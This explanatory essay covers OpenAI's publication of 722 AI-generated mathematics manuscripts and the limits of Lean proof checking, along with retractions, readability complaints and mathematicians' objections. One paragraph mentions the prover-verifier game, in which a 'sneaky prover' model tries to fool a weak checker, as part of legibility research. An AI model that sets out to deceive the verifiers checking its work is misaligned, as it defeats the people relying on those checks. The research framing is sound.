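People can accept a mathematical result without trusting its author or reading the model's reasoning, because a computer can check the proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. Many but not all of the proofs came with versions in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs.

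A proof in Lean begins with definitions and a formal statement of the theorem. A small program then accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results by fixed rules. In the prover-verifier game, Lean would be a simple verifier that a sneaky prover could fool only through a bug in the checking program. However, a proof that Lean accepts can be unreadable to people, so writing for a weak checker doesn't always help human readers. It probably helped in the experiments by Kirchner and colleagues because the small model and the contractors were given the same ordinary prose.

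Lean guarantees only the formal statement, which somebody still has to translate into ordinary mathematics. When Lean subtracts one natural number from another, it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. It will accept a proof that a − b is never negative for any natural numbers a and b. A reader who takes the minus sign in its usual sense would then believe something false, even though the proof contains no mistake. Such a mismatch is much harder to spot in a long chain of new definitions than in one line. Lean's check also doesn't cover the manuscript published with the proof, which might contain a wrong step that the formal version avoids.

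Where there is no Lean proof, readers have to find the mistakes. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. Less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting the proof in some and clarifying the claimed result in others.

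Experts have had trouble even reading some of the manuscripts. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes how one of its author's senior colleagues tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". This is one person's opinion of one paper, and it concerns the writing rather than the truth of the result.

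Other mathematicians object to the whole approach. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that before the release, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had signed an open letter warning that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. After the release, the Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and called for a science centred on human understanding. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, shared its statement, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

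Their complaint is partly practical. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers for years?* reports doubts about whether the solutions are clear enough for others to build on, and notes that working through a hard problem often produces new techniques and connects different fields. OpenAI has partly addressed these objections by publishing summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families. It also says it will fund workshops and conferences on understanding the major results.

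International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes one of the claimed results as a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis, which remains unproved, would lower that bound to 1/2. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who had done this would receive an instant Fields Medal. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed the result. Somebody edited the manuscript to make it more readable, a step that OpenAI's standard procedure didn't include.

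If the result holds up, a number theorist can use it in her own proofs about primes without understanding why it is true. She might also want to know whether the same method could lower the figure to 3/4. To find out, she would need to know which part of the argument produces 7/8 and what would happen if she changed that part. She couldn't learn this from Lean's confirmation that the proof is valid.
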